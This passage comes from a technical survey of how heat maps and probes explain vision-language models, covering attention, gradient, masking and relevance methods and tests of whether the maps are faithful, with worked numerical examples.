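Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, built a captioning model that computes a map as part of writing each word. Its image network outputs a vector $a_i$ for each of 14 × 14 locations. Before word $t$, a small network $f$ scores every location using the text generator's previous state $h_{t-1}$. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the generator receives the weighted sum:

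$$\alpha_{ti} = \frac{\exp f(a_i, h_{t-1})}{\sum_k \exp f(a_k, h_{t-1})}, \qquad z_t = \beta_t \sum_i \alpha_{ti}\, a_i.$$

The model also computes the number $\beta_t$ from the previous state and uses it to scale the whole image contribution up or down. To draw the map, Xu and colleagues enlarged the grid of weights by a factor of 16 and blurred it.

The weights for each word add up to one even when the word doesn't depend on the image, so the map for "of" has as much total weight as the map for "lamp". A small $\beta_t$ would reduce the image's contribution, but the map doesn't show $\beta_t$. Training included a penalty that pushed each location's weights to add up to about one over the whole caption, so some of the attention to an empty stretch of road may come from the penalty and not from the model using that region.

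That model had a single attention layer. *Explaining transformer-based image captioning models* points out that later captioning models have many layers with several heads each, which makes their attention much harder to visualise. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 has 1,024 heads, and each has its own weights for the 576 visual tokens. To map the answer "red", a researcher takes the weights on visual tokens from the position that predicts "red" and arranges them in a 24 × 24 grid. The researcher must then choose one head, average several, or combine the layers.

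Attention rollout is a common way to combine attention weights across layers. It averages the heads in each layer, adds the identity matrix because each position also keeps its own previous state, and multiplies the resulting matrices. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) object in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* that rollout cannot distinguish attention that raised the answer's score from attention that lowered it.

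Attention maps also have bright spots that have nothing to do with the word. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that these spots stay in the same places whether the word is "knife" or "cup". They call the tokens there visual attention sinks, after a similar effect in text models, and recognise them by extreme values in a few fixed components of the hidden state. For a hidden state $x$ of length $D$ and a set $\mathcal{D}$ of such components, their score is

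$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x_k^2}}.$$

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the set contains components 1415 and 2533, and a token counts as a sink if its score is at least 20, meaning that one of these components is at least 20 times as large as the root mean square of the whole vector. The marker that opens the text sequence has extreme values in the same components, so the sinks probably come from the underlying language model.

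Kang and colleagues then blocked the text tokens from attending to the visual sinks, and performance hardly changed. Blocking the same number of random visual tokens lowered it considerably. A sink contributes little to a head's output despite its large attention weight. Leaving the sinks out of a heat map therefore removes bright spots that the answer didn't depend on.

Kang and colleagues also redirected the attention wasted on sinks to try to improve the model's answers. They selected heads that gave visual tokens at least 20% of their attention weight, with most of that weight outside the sinks. In those heads, they took 60% of the weight on sinks, including text sinks, and distributed it among the other visual tokens in proportion to their existing weights.

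### Gradients

A gradient measures how much an output score would change if some number inside the model changed slightly. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use gradients to weight the feature maps of a convolutional network. Each feature map $A^k$ is a grid that records where one learned pattern appears in the image. If $y$ is the score of an answer before softmax and $Z$ the number of cells in the grid, then

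$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the last layer has just two feature maps for the street photograph, with the lamp at the top left:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the gradients of the score for "red" average 0.5 over the first map and −0.2 over the second, the heat map is

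$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -0.2 \\ 0.4 & -0.4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Selvaraju and colleagues apply ReLU to keep only the regions that support the answer, since negative cells probably belong to other answers, so the map doesn't show evidence against "red". Averaging the gradients also discards their positions, so Grad-CAM gives a pattern the same weight wherever it appears.

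Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and a partial backward pass. The score $y$ can be that of an answer or a caption. The method also works on early captioning models that compressed the image into a single vector, because the convolutional layers before that vector still have a spatial grid. LLaVA-CAM later applied a variant of Grad-CAM to the tokens that LLaVA generates.

Chefer and colleagues developed a method for transformers, called relevance propagation here, that tracks how information mixes from layer to layer. For each layer, they multiply every attention weight by the gradient of the answer's score with respect to that weight, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads. The resulting matrix $\bar{A}$ updates a running record $R$, which starts as the identity matrix:

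$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R.$$

Suppose a sequence contains a lamp patch, a car patch and a final position that gives the answer. In the first layer, the car patch attends to the lamp patch with a value of 0.4 in $\bar{A}$. In the second layer, the final position attends to the lamp patch with a value of 0.1 and to the car patch with 0.5. The lamp's relevance to the answer is then $0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.3$. A map of the last layer's attention alone would miss the 0.2 that comes through the car patch.

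This rule is enough for models that put image and text into one sequence. Some older models, such as LXMERT, process the two separately and exchange information through dedicated attention layers. For these, Chefer and colleagues keep four records: text to text, image to image, and one for each direction between them. The two that connect image and text start at zero because no information has crossed yet. When text reads from the image, the update is

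$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar{R}^{tt})^{\top}\bar{A}\,\bar{R}^{ii},$$

where $\bar{R}^{tt}$ and $\bar{R}^{ii}$ are normalised records of the mixing that has already taken place within the text and within the image. The heat map is the row of $R^{ti}$ that belongs to the token used for the answer.

### Masking parts of the image

The simplest perturbation method, occlusion, covers one cell at a time and records how far the answer's probability drops. It can miss evidence that appears twice. If two traffic lights are red, covering either one may barely change the probability, so both would get scores near zero.

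Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, search over sets of regions instead. Their method, EAGLE, first divides the picture into irregular regions of similar pixels, 64 in the main version. For a set $S$ of the regions $V$, a question $q$ and the output tokens $y_t$ that need explaining, it computes

$$F(S) = \sum_t \Big[p(y_t \mid S, q, y_{<t}) + 1 - p(y_t \mid V \setminus S, q, y_{<t})\Big].$$

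The first probability is high if the regions in $S$ are sufficient for the output, and the second is low if the output needs them. For instance, if the lamp alone gives "red" a probability of 0.7 and the photograph without the lamp gives it 0.2, the lamp scores 0.7 + (1 − 0.2) = 1.5. If the car's brake lights alone give 0.5 and the photograph without them gives 0.6, they score 0.5 + (1 − 0.6) = 0.9.

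EAGLE picks the region that scores best alone, then the region that scores best together with the first, and continues until it has ranked them all. The first region is the brightest on the map, and each later region is darker than the one before it by the amount that $F$ changed when EAGLE added it. Ranking $n$ regions requires scoring $n(n+1)/2$ candidate sets, or 2,080 for 64 regions. Scoring each set requires two masked images, one with only those regions and one without them.

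Picking one region at a time can miss regions that are useful only in combination. If the border between two regions splits the word on a street sign, neither half may be readable alone, so the search may add both late. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches directly for the best set of a fixed size. Its TRACE method draws random sets, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and makes their regions more likely to be drawn in the next round. It returns the best set it has tried, which may not be the best possible one. The paper also proposes CoPAIR, which tests large groups of regions, singly and in pairs, to find a good start for the one-at-a-time search.

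*AnswerMap* (2026) shows the model strips of the image instead of masking parts of it. The method cuts the picture into $K$ horizontal and $K$ vertical bands, shows each band alone, and asks whether the thing in question, such as a red traffic light, is in it. It compares the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as the first answer token and turns them into a probability of "yes". The score of a cell is the product for its row and column:

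$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\, p_j^{\text{col}}.$$

If the lamp's row gets 0.9 and its column 0.8, the cell where they cross scores 0.72. An 8 × 8 map takes 16 runs, compared with 65 for occlusion on the same grid. A second version multiplies the maps from a 3 × 3 grid and a 5 × 5 grid. It also takes 16 runs, and it divides each side of the picture into seven parts because the inner borders of the two grids never coincide.

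The product cannot represent two separate objects correctly. If one red light is at the top left and another is at the bottom right, both rows and both columns score high, so the map also highlights the empty top right and bottom left corners.

*AnswerMap* claims that its maps depend on the image by construction, because the strips differ only in their content. This is true of the maps, but the original answer may still have come from the language prior.

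### Words that depend on earlier words

In a caption, a word like the "light" in "traffic light" may owe little to the photograph. EAGLE keeps the earlier words fixed while it masks the image, so it measures only what the image adds to them. It also scores how much each word relies on the image. If $p_r$ is the word's probability when the model sees the top $r$ regions of the ranking, the score is

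$$I = \sum_r \big(p_r - \min_j p_j\big).$$

A word with a probability of 0.9 at every step scores zero, which suggests it comes from the language prior. With four regions, a word whose probability goes 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 scores 1.8, and one that goes 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 scores 0.6. The pseudocode in the paper's supplement instead sums the distance below the highest probability, which would swap these two scores.

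In *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply each visual token's last-layer hidden state by the output weights of the word being explained and keep only positive results. This is the logit lens applied to a single word. Earlier words can influence the resulting map. In one example, the map for "fork" also highlights a plate, which the caption had already mentioned. They try to remove this influence by subtraction.

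To correct this, Li and colleagues make a weighted average of the maps of all earlier words, including those in the prompt. An earlier word gets more weight if the hidden state at its position also favours "fork", and earlier copies of "fork" itself get none. They then subtract this context map $E$ from the word's own map $A$, scaled by the least-squares factor

$$s = \frac{\langle A, E \rangle}{\langle E, E \rangle}.$$

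Suppose the map for "fork" scores 4 on the fork and 3 on the plate, and the context map scores 1 and 2. Then $s = (4 \times 1 + 3 \times 2)/(1 + 4) = 2$. Subtracting twice the context map leaves 2 on the fork and −1 on the plate, which the method sets to zero. Finally, a filter removes isolated bright patches. It sorts the nine values in each 3 × 3 window and averages them, giving the most weight to those ranked near the middle.

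The earlier word "plate" cannot have changed the visual tokens, because the causal mask prevents them from attending to later text. With the same photograph and prompt, the uncorrected map for "fork" would be identical if the caption had never mentioned a plate. Li and colleagues describe the bright plate in that map as interference from the earlier word, but a more likely explanation is that related words have similar output weights and each patch contains information about its surroundings. The correction compares maps without intervening in the model, although Li and colleagues call it "estimated causal inference". It can also remove real evidence. In "traffic light", both words refer to the same patches, so subtracting the map for "traffic" may erase most of the map for "light".

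*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of subtraction but changes both maps. The method first transforms the picture in several ways so that the patch borders fall in different places, computes a map for each version, and averages the results. This makes the results depend less on where the borders cut an object.

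To compute the context map, Liang and colleagues compare the model's most likely words at each earlier position with its most likely words at the current one. The overlap $r_j$ depends most on agreement near the top of the two lists, and the weight of position $j$ is proportional to $1 - r_j$. For example, two earlier words with overlaps of 0.9 and 0.1 get weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Li and colleagues do roughly the opposite, giving the most weight to earlier words that are closely related to the current one. Liang and colleagues reason that related words may share real evidence with the current word, which subtracting their maps would remove. Because the two methods subtract such different things, it is premature to call either one "the influence of context".

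When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, earlier words are part of how the image reaches the answer, and subtracting them would hide that route. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, follow the route with a method called VTRACE. For every pair of tokens, they estimate how much the earlier one contributes directly to the later one. They take the vector that attention carries between them, subtract the average for image or text tokens, and measure how well the remainder aligns with the later token's total update from attention. These estimates form a matrix $W$, rescaled so that its largest entry is about one. The sum over all direct and indirect paths is

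$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \gamma^3 W^3 + \cdots = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of longer paths. Suppose a patch showing an officer's cap contributes 0.05 directly to the answer, 0.5 to the word "badge" and 0.4 to "wearing", and these words contribute 0.6 and 0.5 to the answer. With $\gamma = 1$, the cap's total is 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.55, most of it through the two words. In a real example of this kind, the cap ranked 164th of 176 patches by direct contribution, 51st by the strongest path, and 2nd when VTRACE added up all paths.

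VTRACE then multiplies each token's total contribution to the output by one plus what the token received from earlier tokens. This may favour patches near the bottom of the picture, because they come later in the sequence and have more tokens before them. Finally, VTRACE masks the image tokens, the prompt's text tokens and both together, and uses Shapley values to divide the total between image and text. This step rescales the image scores but doesn't change the patches' ranking.

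### Choosing heads for each word

Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, first identify the attention heads that matter for a word and draw the map from those alone. Ideally, they would block each head's attention to the image and measure how far the word's score drops, but doing so for every head and word would take too long. They estimate the drop from gradients. For one head with attention weights $A_j$, gradients $G_j$ of the word's score with respect to those weights, and a set $B$ of blocked patches, the estimate is

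$$\Delta \approx \frac{\sum_{j \in B} A_j (G_j - \bar{G})}{1 - \sum_{j \in B} A_j}, \qquad \bar{G} = \sum_k A_k G_k.$$

The formula accounts for how blocking a patch shifts its weight to other tokens. Suppose a head gives 0.3 of its weight to the lamp, 0.2 to another patch and 0.5 to text, with gradients of 4, 1 and 0. Then $\bar{G}$ is 1.4, and blocking the lamp lowers the score by about 0.3 × 2.6 / 0.7 = 1.11.

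WISH blocks only patches with positive contributions, ranks all heads by the estimated drop, and keeps those ranked above the point where the scores level out. For the word "sheep" in one LLaVA-1.5 caption, it kept 71 of 1,024 heads. It then takes each selected head's positive gradients, smooths them with a 3 × 3 median filter, and combines the heads using a weighted median that gives the highest-ranked heads the most weight.

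The estimated drop is in the logit lens score at the head's own layer, so later layers could still cancel the effect. The map uses the gradients without the attention weights, which keeps attention sinks from dominating it. However, a patch that the head barely attended to can appear bright if more attention to it would have raised the score.

WISH's maps for articles often highlight the object named next. In "leads a horse", for example, the map for "a" covers part of the horse. Wahba and colleagues call this look-ahead grounding. If they are right, an earlier word can depend on the same image evidence as a later one, which is another reason to be careful about subtracting earlier words' maps.

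### Cost and access

The methods differ greatly in what they need from the model and how much computation they take.

| Method | Needed from the model | Work for one map |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Attention weights | One run |
| Relevance propagation | Attention weights and gradients | One run forward and one backward |
| Token activation map | Hidden states and output weights | One run |
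| WISH | Hidden states, attention weights, output weights and gradients | Gradients at every layer |
| Occlusion, 8 × 8 grid | Output probabilities | 65 runs |
| EAGLE, 64 regions | Output probabilities | 2,080 sets of regions |
| *AnswerMap*, 8 × 8 grid | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" | 16 runs |

Chen and colleagues timed four methods on single caption words with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Token activation maps took 4.9 seconds, LLaVA-CAM 24.5, iGOS++ (which uses gradients to optimise a mask) 53.1, and EAGLE 435.6. EAGLE, though slowest, needed the least memory, at about 18 gigabytes. Token activation maps needed about 19, while LLaVA-CAM needed 44 and iGOS++ 82 because storing gradients takes a lot of space.

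Methods that need hidden states, attention weights or gradients cannot explain commercial models that are available only through an online interface. EAGLE needs none of these, but the interface must return the probabilities of words the user supplies. *AnswerMap* needs only the probabilities for the first answer token, and includes a map made this way with GPT-6-sol. *AnswerMap* cuts the bands from the image itself, so the user does not need to know how the model divides an image into patches or merges them into visual tokens.

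## Whether heat maps are faithful and useful

Different methods can draw different heat maps for the same answer, so researchers need tests to decide which map to trust. They have tested whether the output depends on the marked regions, whether people look at the same regions, whether a map reveals that an answer is wrong, and whether it helps a person predict the model's behavior. Passing one test is little evidence that a map will pass the others. For example, if a model relies on a car's brake lights but people answering the same question look elsewhere, a map that marks the brake lights would pass the first test and fail the second.

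### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes regions from the picture, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the probability of the original output after each step. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the regions in the same order. If $V$ is the whole picture, $\pi_b$ the top fraction $b$ of the ranking and $y$ the output, the scores are the areas under the two curves:

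$$\text{deletion} = \int_0^1 p(y \mid V \setminus \pi_b)\,db, \qquad \text{insertion} = \int_0^1 p(y \mid \pi_b)\,db.$$

A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Suppose the street photograph has four regions, and a map ranks them in the order lamp, brake lights, road and sky. The probability of "red" is 0.9 for the whole picture, and removing the regions one by one lowers it to 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Joining these five points with straight lines gives a deletion score of 0.31. Restoring the regions in the same order raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, which gives an insertion score of 0.79. A map with the reverse ranking would get 0.79 for deletion and 0.31 for insertion.

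If both tests fill the missing regions in the same way, a random ranking gets the same score on each on average, because the model receives random parts of the picture either way. The gap between the two scores is therefore a useful check. The tests also depend on the starting value, which in the example is the 0.2 probability that the language prior alone gives "red". If it were 0.85, the curves could change only slightly, and the tests could hardly distinguish a good map from a bad one.

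Chen and colleagues ran these tests on EAGLE, their search for the regions that most affect an output. They used captions for COCO photographs and answers to MMVP, a set of questions designed to expose visual errors. They scored the whole output and, separately, only its image-sensitive tokens, those whose score changed by more than 0.2 after masking the entire image. The table gives EAGLE's average improvement over the better of two older methods, LLaVA-CAM and iGOS++, for LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-4B.

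| Test | Captions | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion, whole output | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| Deletion, whole output | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Insertion, image-sensitive tokens | 36.6% | 20.6% |
| Deletion, image-sensitive tokens | 24.6% | 8.1% |

Insertion gains are much smaller for questions than for captions when both are measured the same way. The paper's introduction gives similar figures for the two, 20.0% for captions and 20.6% for questions, but the first covers whole captions and the second covers only image-sensitive tokens. Chen and colleagues explain that much of the output for questions relies on reasoning and language priors, not purely on visual evidence.

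The raw scores fit that explanation. For LLaVA-1.5, EAGLE's insertion and deletion scores are 0.597 and 0.455 on captions, a gap of 0.14. On questions they are 0.796 and 0.747, a gap of 0.05. LLaVA-CAM scores 0.530 and 0.532 on the same captions, about what a random ranking would achieve.

EAGLE has an advantage in this comparison because its search maximises nearly the same quantity that the tests measure. Its high scores show that regions with a strong effect exist and that the older methods miss many of them. They are weaker evidence that EAGLE would outperform those methods on a test it had not optimised for.

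### Whether masking is a fair test

Ordinary training photographs do not have grey rectangles cut out of them, so a model may change its answer after a deletion because the picture looks strange rather than because the evidence is gone. This objection applies to every deletion test and to the maps that researchers compute by masking.

One reply is to fill the deleted regions in different ways, and another is to delete random regions of the same size for comparison. *AnswerMap* does both. It divides each picture into 64 cells, deletes the eight that a heat map ranks highest, and counts how many previously correct answers change. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-4B, with the deleted cells filled in grey, on 400 TextVQA questions about text in photographs and 800 GQA questions about objects and their relations.

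| Source of the deleted cells | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Map built from strips of the image | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Relevance propagation | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Token activation map | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Attention weights, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random cells | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Blurring the cells instead of greying them changes the TextVQA figures by less than one point, so the unusual look of grey squares can't explain the ranking. The random deletions show that general damage accounts for only a small part of the effect. Neither check is conclusive, because a blurred patch is also unusual, and random cells often cover empty wall or sky, where a hole may disturb the model less than one in the middle of a sign.

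On GQA, deleting the cells with the most attention changed fewer answers than deleting random cells. The strip method's lead over occlusion is less secure than the table suggests. On three other models the lead was between 0.4 and 0.8 points, so the method's main advantage there was that it needed a quarter as many runs as occlusion.

Researchers can also leave the picture intact. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) lowers chosen heads' attention to the image while the model answers a four-option question about what the image shows, and measures the drop in probability. It repeats this with an unrelated photograph that fits none of the options and subtracts the second drop from the first. General damage from the intervention should appear in both drops and cancel out.

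The second drop was close to zero, so subtracting it changed little, and other sets of heads were more useful controls. Masking random sets of 200 or 400 heads, whole layers, or heads that mostly attend to sinks or text gave scores between −0.001 and 0.025, compared with 0.125 for the chosen heads. This design tests heads rather than image regions. A second version, which is closer to a test of heat maps, hides one cell of a 2 × 2 picture from the heads and compares the result with hiding another cell of equal size.

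Masking a region can also fail to reveal that a model relies on it. Lan and Walter (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, report that removing a substantial fraction of the image tokens lowered performance only very slightly on a widely used hallucination benchmark. If a model can answer with much of the image removed, a small loss after deleting one region doesn't show that the model didn't use that region when it was present. After the deletion, the model may find the same evidence elsewhere in the image or rely on the language prior.

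According to *AnswerMap*, the 2026 paper *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* found that the faithfulness of attention varies from input to input, and that often no attended region is individually necessary. If an image contains two red traffic lights, for example, the model can still answer when either one is hidden, so occlusion misses both, and a test that deletes one region at a time would wrongly fail a map that marks them. An average over a whole dataset doesn't distinguish such cases from those where attention really is on irrelevant regions.

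### Results for single words

Wahba and colleagues tested WISH, which builds its heat maps from selected attention heads, on six models and four datasets. For each fraction of deleted pixels, they computed how much the average log-probability of the target words fell. They plotted this drop instead of the probability, so a high deletion score and a low insertion score are good.

WISH beat both of its main rivals, token activation maps and DEX-AR, in 40 of 48 comparisons. DEX-AR combines attention gradients from all heads. Four of the eight exceptions were on ImageNet, where the target is a single class name, and the other four came from one model, GLM-4.6V-Flash. With that model on VQA v2, WISH had a deletion score of 1.11, only just above plain attention (1.09) and below the 2016 method Grad-CAM (1.32).

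For the questions, Wahba and colleagues made the model produce the annotated answer and then explained that answer. If the model would have answered "green" and the annotation is "red", the test measures which regions support "red". For captions, they explained the model's own words. WISH had its largest lead on captions.

### Whether people look at the same regions

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) showed people blurred photographs and let them sharpen the parts they needed to answer a question. The resulting dataset, VQA-HAT, stores the sharpened parts for each question as a human attention map. These maps record what people chose to uncover, which is close to but not the same as where their eyes rested. Das and colleagues compared them with the attention maps of question answering models and concluded that the models did not seem to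 attend to the same regions as people.

Newer work shows how much that conclusion depends on the map. Shen (2025) computed six kinds of map for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and compared them with human maps from VQA-HAT. Shen's own method, GLIMPSE, combines attention weights and gradients, gives later layers more weight, and averages the maps of all the words in a response. Shen also ran deletion tests on all of these maps, including the human ones. The deletion score is the area under the deletion curve for the first 30% of patches, and lower is better.

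| Map | Rank correlation with human maps | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation, all layers | −0.153 | 0.896 |
| Attention rollout | −0.010 | 0.901 |
| Attention weights | 0.015 | 0.723 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 | 0.782 |
| Relevance propagation, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.719 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 0.617 |
| Human attention | – | 0.589 |

The same model appears to look at regions that people avoid or at regions they favour, depending on the method. An earlier study with an iGOS++ map found a correlation of −0.20 and concluded that models look at very different regions from people. Shen attributes this result to the choice of map, although the two studies used different models and possibly different questions. GLIMPSE's own figure also depends on its settings. Its match with the human maps collapses without the extra weight for later layers, and Shen reports the settings that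 gave the best scores.

In the deletion test, removing the regions that people had uncovered hurt the model's answer more than removing the regions marked by any of the six maps. The model therefore depended on much the same evidence as people did, and every map missed some of it. The two tests can also give different results. Attention weights and the last-12-layer version of relevance propagation score almost equally on deletion, but only the second resembles human attention.

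A heat map can differ from the regions people choose without the map or the model being at fault. In one of Shen's examples, the question about a photograph was "What type of court is this?" People had uncovered the tennis player, while the map marked the orange surface and the lines, and the model correctly answered that it was a clay court.

Another way to learn where a model looks is to prompt it for a location. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) prompted Qwen and Gemma to predict where people look when they search a scene for an object. The predictions matched human eye movements better than maps made from the models' attention weights did. *AnswerMap* prompted Qwen3-VL-4B to point at an object, then scored each map by the probability that it ranks the cell containing that point above a random cell. The strip method scored 0.82 and the best attention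 layer scored 0.38, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

These comparisons are evidence against using attention weights as a guide to what information the model has about a location. They are weaker evidence of what an answer depended on, because a model can learn from text and pictures where people tend to look. Its heat map can correctly highlight a traffic light even when its answer about the light's colour comes from the language prior.

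*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) applies both kinds of test to models that read chest X-rays. It checks whether heat maps overlap with the marked abnormality more than with shifted or random boxes, whether they match outlines drawn by radiologists, and whether covering the highlighted patches changes the output. Every vision-language model in the study failed at least one of the three tests. Image classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all of them, so the tests are possible to pass.

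### Attention shape and wrong answers

People may trust an answer more if the map has one sharp spot on the right object. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested whether such maps do go with correct answers, using LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. At each layer they averaged the attention on image patches over all heads and answer tokens, and rescaled it to add up to one. They then measured its shape in two ways. The first is the spatial entropy

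$$H = -\sum_s m_s \log m_s,$$

where $m_s$ is the share of patch $s$. Attention spread evenly over four patches has an entropy of 1.39, while 97% on one patch and 1% on each of the other three gives 0.17. The second is the number of separate spots, beyond the first, that remain when only the top 30% of the attention is kept.

On 3,090 items, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy (95% CI −0.047 to 0.024) and 0.001 for the number of spots (95% CI −0.034 to 0.036), so any linear relationship is very weak. In one example, PaliGemma's attention formed a single sharp spot when it wrongly answered that a dog was not wearing a collar.

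Yet masking the 30% of patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 points for PaliGemma. The main text of the paper does not give the drop for masking as many random patches, so part of the loss may come from hiding 30% of the image, regardless of which patches.

The near-zero correlation and the loss from masking are compatible because a model can need the patches it attends to even if the sharpness of its attention doesn't help to find its wrong answers. Suppose a model's attention is sharp for 50 photographs of traffic lights and diffuse for another 50, and it answers 40 in each group correctly. The correlation between sharpness and correctness is zero. If masking the most attended patches lowers the number of correct answers to 35 in each group, accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, but it is still the same for both groups.

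Entropy also doesn't measure where the attention goes or what information the model takes from there. It stays the same if a sharp spot of attention moves from the lamp to the brake lights. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that models often attend to the right evidence and still answer wrongly.

Mann and colleagues used AUROC to compare several ways of predicting whether an answer is correct. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On POPE's adversarial questions, the shape of attention scored about 0.50 for all three models. A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA reached 0.725, and a probe on a single hidden state of LLaVA reached 0.956.

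This is also consistent with the loss from masking. Attention weights record where the model took information from, while a later hidden state also contains that information and the results of the layers' processing. A probe of the hidden state can therefore detect signs of an error that don't appear in the attention pattern. The 0.725 result shows that attention is somewhat informative, but a person could hardly see a pattern spread across 32 layers in a heat map.

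The probe's advantage is less general than the LLaVA figures suggest. It reached 0.971 for Qwen2-VL but only 0.738 for PaliGemma. Across four benchmarks and three models, it beat the model's own output confidence in 7 of 12 comparisons. The samples are also small. The paper's description of probe training implies that the test set was a fifth of the 1,000 POPE questions. If Qwen2-VL got 87.4% of those right, the probe's 0.971 rests on about 25 wrong answers.

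*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, June 2026) reports the same correlations, masking losses and POPE probe scores as the May paper. It is not an independent replication, because the two papers share code, models and 3,090 items, and all seven May authors are among the nine June authors. The papers disagree in one place, PaliGemma's probe score on the LLaVA-Bench benchmark, which is 0.834 in May and 0.738 in June. The June paper gives every model the same score on LLaVA-Bench as on POPE, which looks like a copying error.

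Other kinds of map may be better at revealing errors. On the full POPE benchmark, Qwen3-VL-4B said "yes" 4,006 times, and 223 of those answers named an object that was not there. The highest cell value in *AnswerMap*'s strip maps separated true from false claims with an AUROC of 0.833. However, each strip's score is the model's answer to a new question about that part of the picture, so the method is more like asking the model again than inspecting how it reached its first answer.

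EAGLE can help with known errors. For wrong yes/no answers, Chen and colleagues computed how regions of the image affected the probability of the right answer, then removed those that lowered it. With at most 10% of the regions removed, EAGLE corrected about twice as many errors as the best alternative. In one case, LLaVA-1.5 had reported a snowboard, and the map traced the error to a surfboard. This correction method requires knowing the right answer in advance, and on a yes/no question any disturbance that flips the answer counts as a correction.

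### Whether maps help people predict a model

*Do Explanations Make VQA Models More Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested whether explanations such as attention maps help people predict a model's behavior. Participants saw images and questions and predicted whether the model would answer correctly, or what it would answer. The explanations did not make these predictions more accurate. People did improve when they saw the model's actual answer after each guess and could learn how it tended to answer.

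One likely reason is that a heat map marks a region of the image but doesn't show how the model interpreted it. The same bright spot on the lamp could accompany the correct answer "red" or the mistaken answer "green". The study also used an older model and older maps, so newer maps might still help.

A new study would need to compare people's predictions with and without the map, and compare both with the predictions of a simple rule. If a model is right 80% of the time, someone who always predicts that it will be right scores 80%. The study would also need to choose the right thing for people to predict. A map that does well on deletion tests should help people predict what happens when part of the picture is covered, because that is what the tests measure. But a map that highlights the lamp of a traffic light may not help them predict whether the model has read the light correctly.

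## Reading what hidden states say about the image

Researchers examine hidden states to find information that heat maps leave out, such as whether the model represented a lamp as red or green. They use either a probe, which they train on labelled examples, or a "lens", which compares a hidden state with vectors that stand for words.

### Linear probes

To find out whether the hidden state at a lamp's patch contains the lamp's colour, a researcher collects photographs with labelled lamps, runs the model on each one and saves the hidden state $h$ at the patch after a chosen layer. The model's own weights stay fixed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write a linear probe as

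$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b),$$

where $p$ holds a probability for each label and training adjusts only $A$ and $b$. With 4,096 numbers in the hidden state and two labels, the probe has 8,194 adjustable numbers. That is enough to fit a few hundred photographs perfectly even if someone had labelled them at random, so only accuracy on new photographs counts. Researchers often train one probe per layer and compare the results.

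High accuracy on new photographs shows that some weighted sum of the hidden state's components separates red lamps from green ones, but not which property of the image makes this possible. The red lamp is usually at the top of a traffic light, so the probe may be using position. A probe for the colours of objects in general could do well by recognising bananas and predicting yellow. Another drawback, as Lin and colleagues point out, is that each probe needs labelled data and its own training.

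### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They trained probes on ELMo, an early text model, to predict each word's part of speech. In the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

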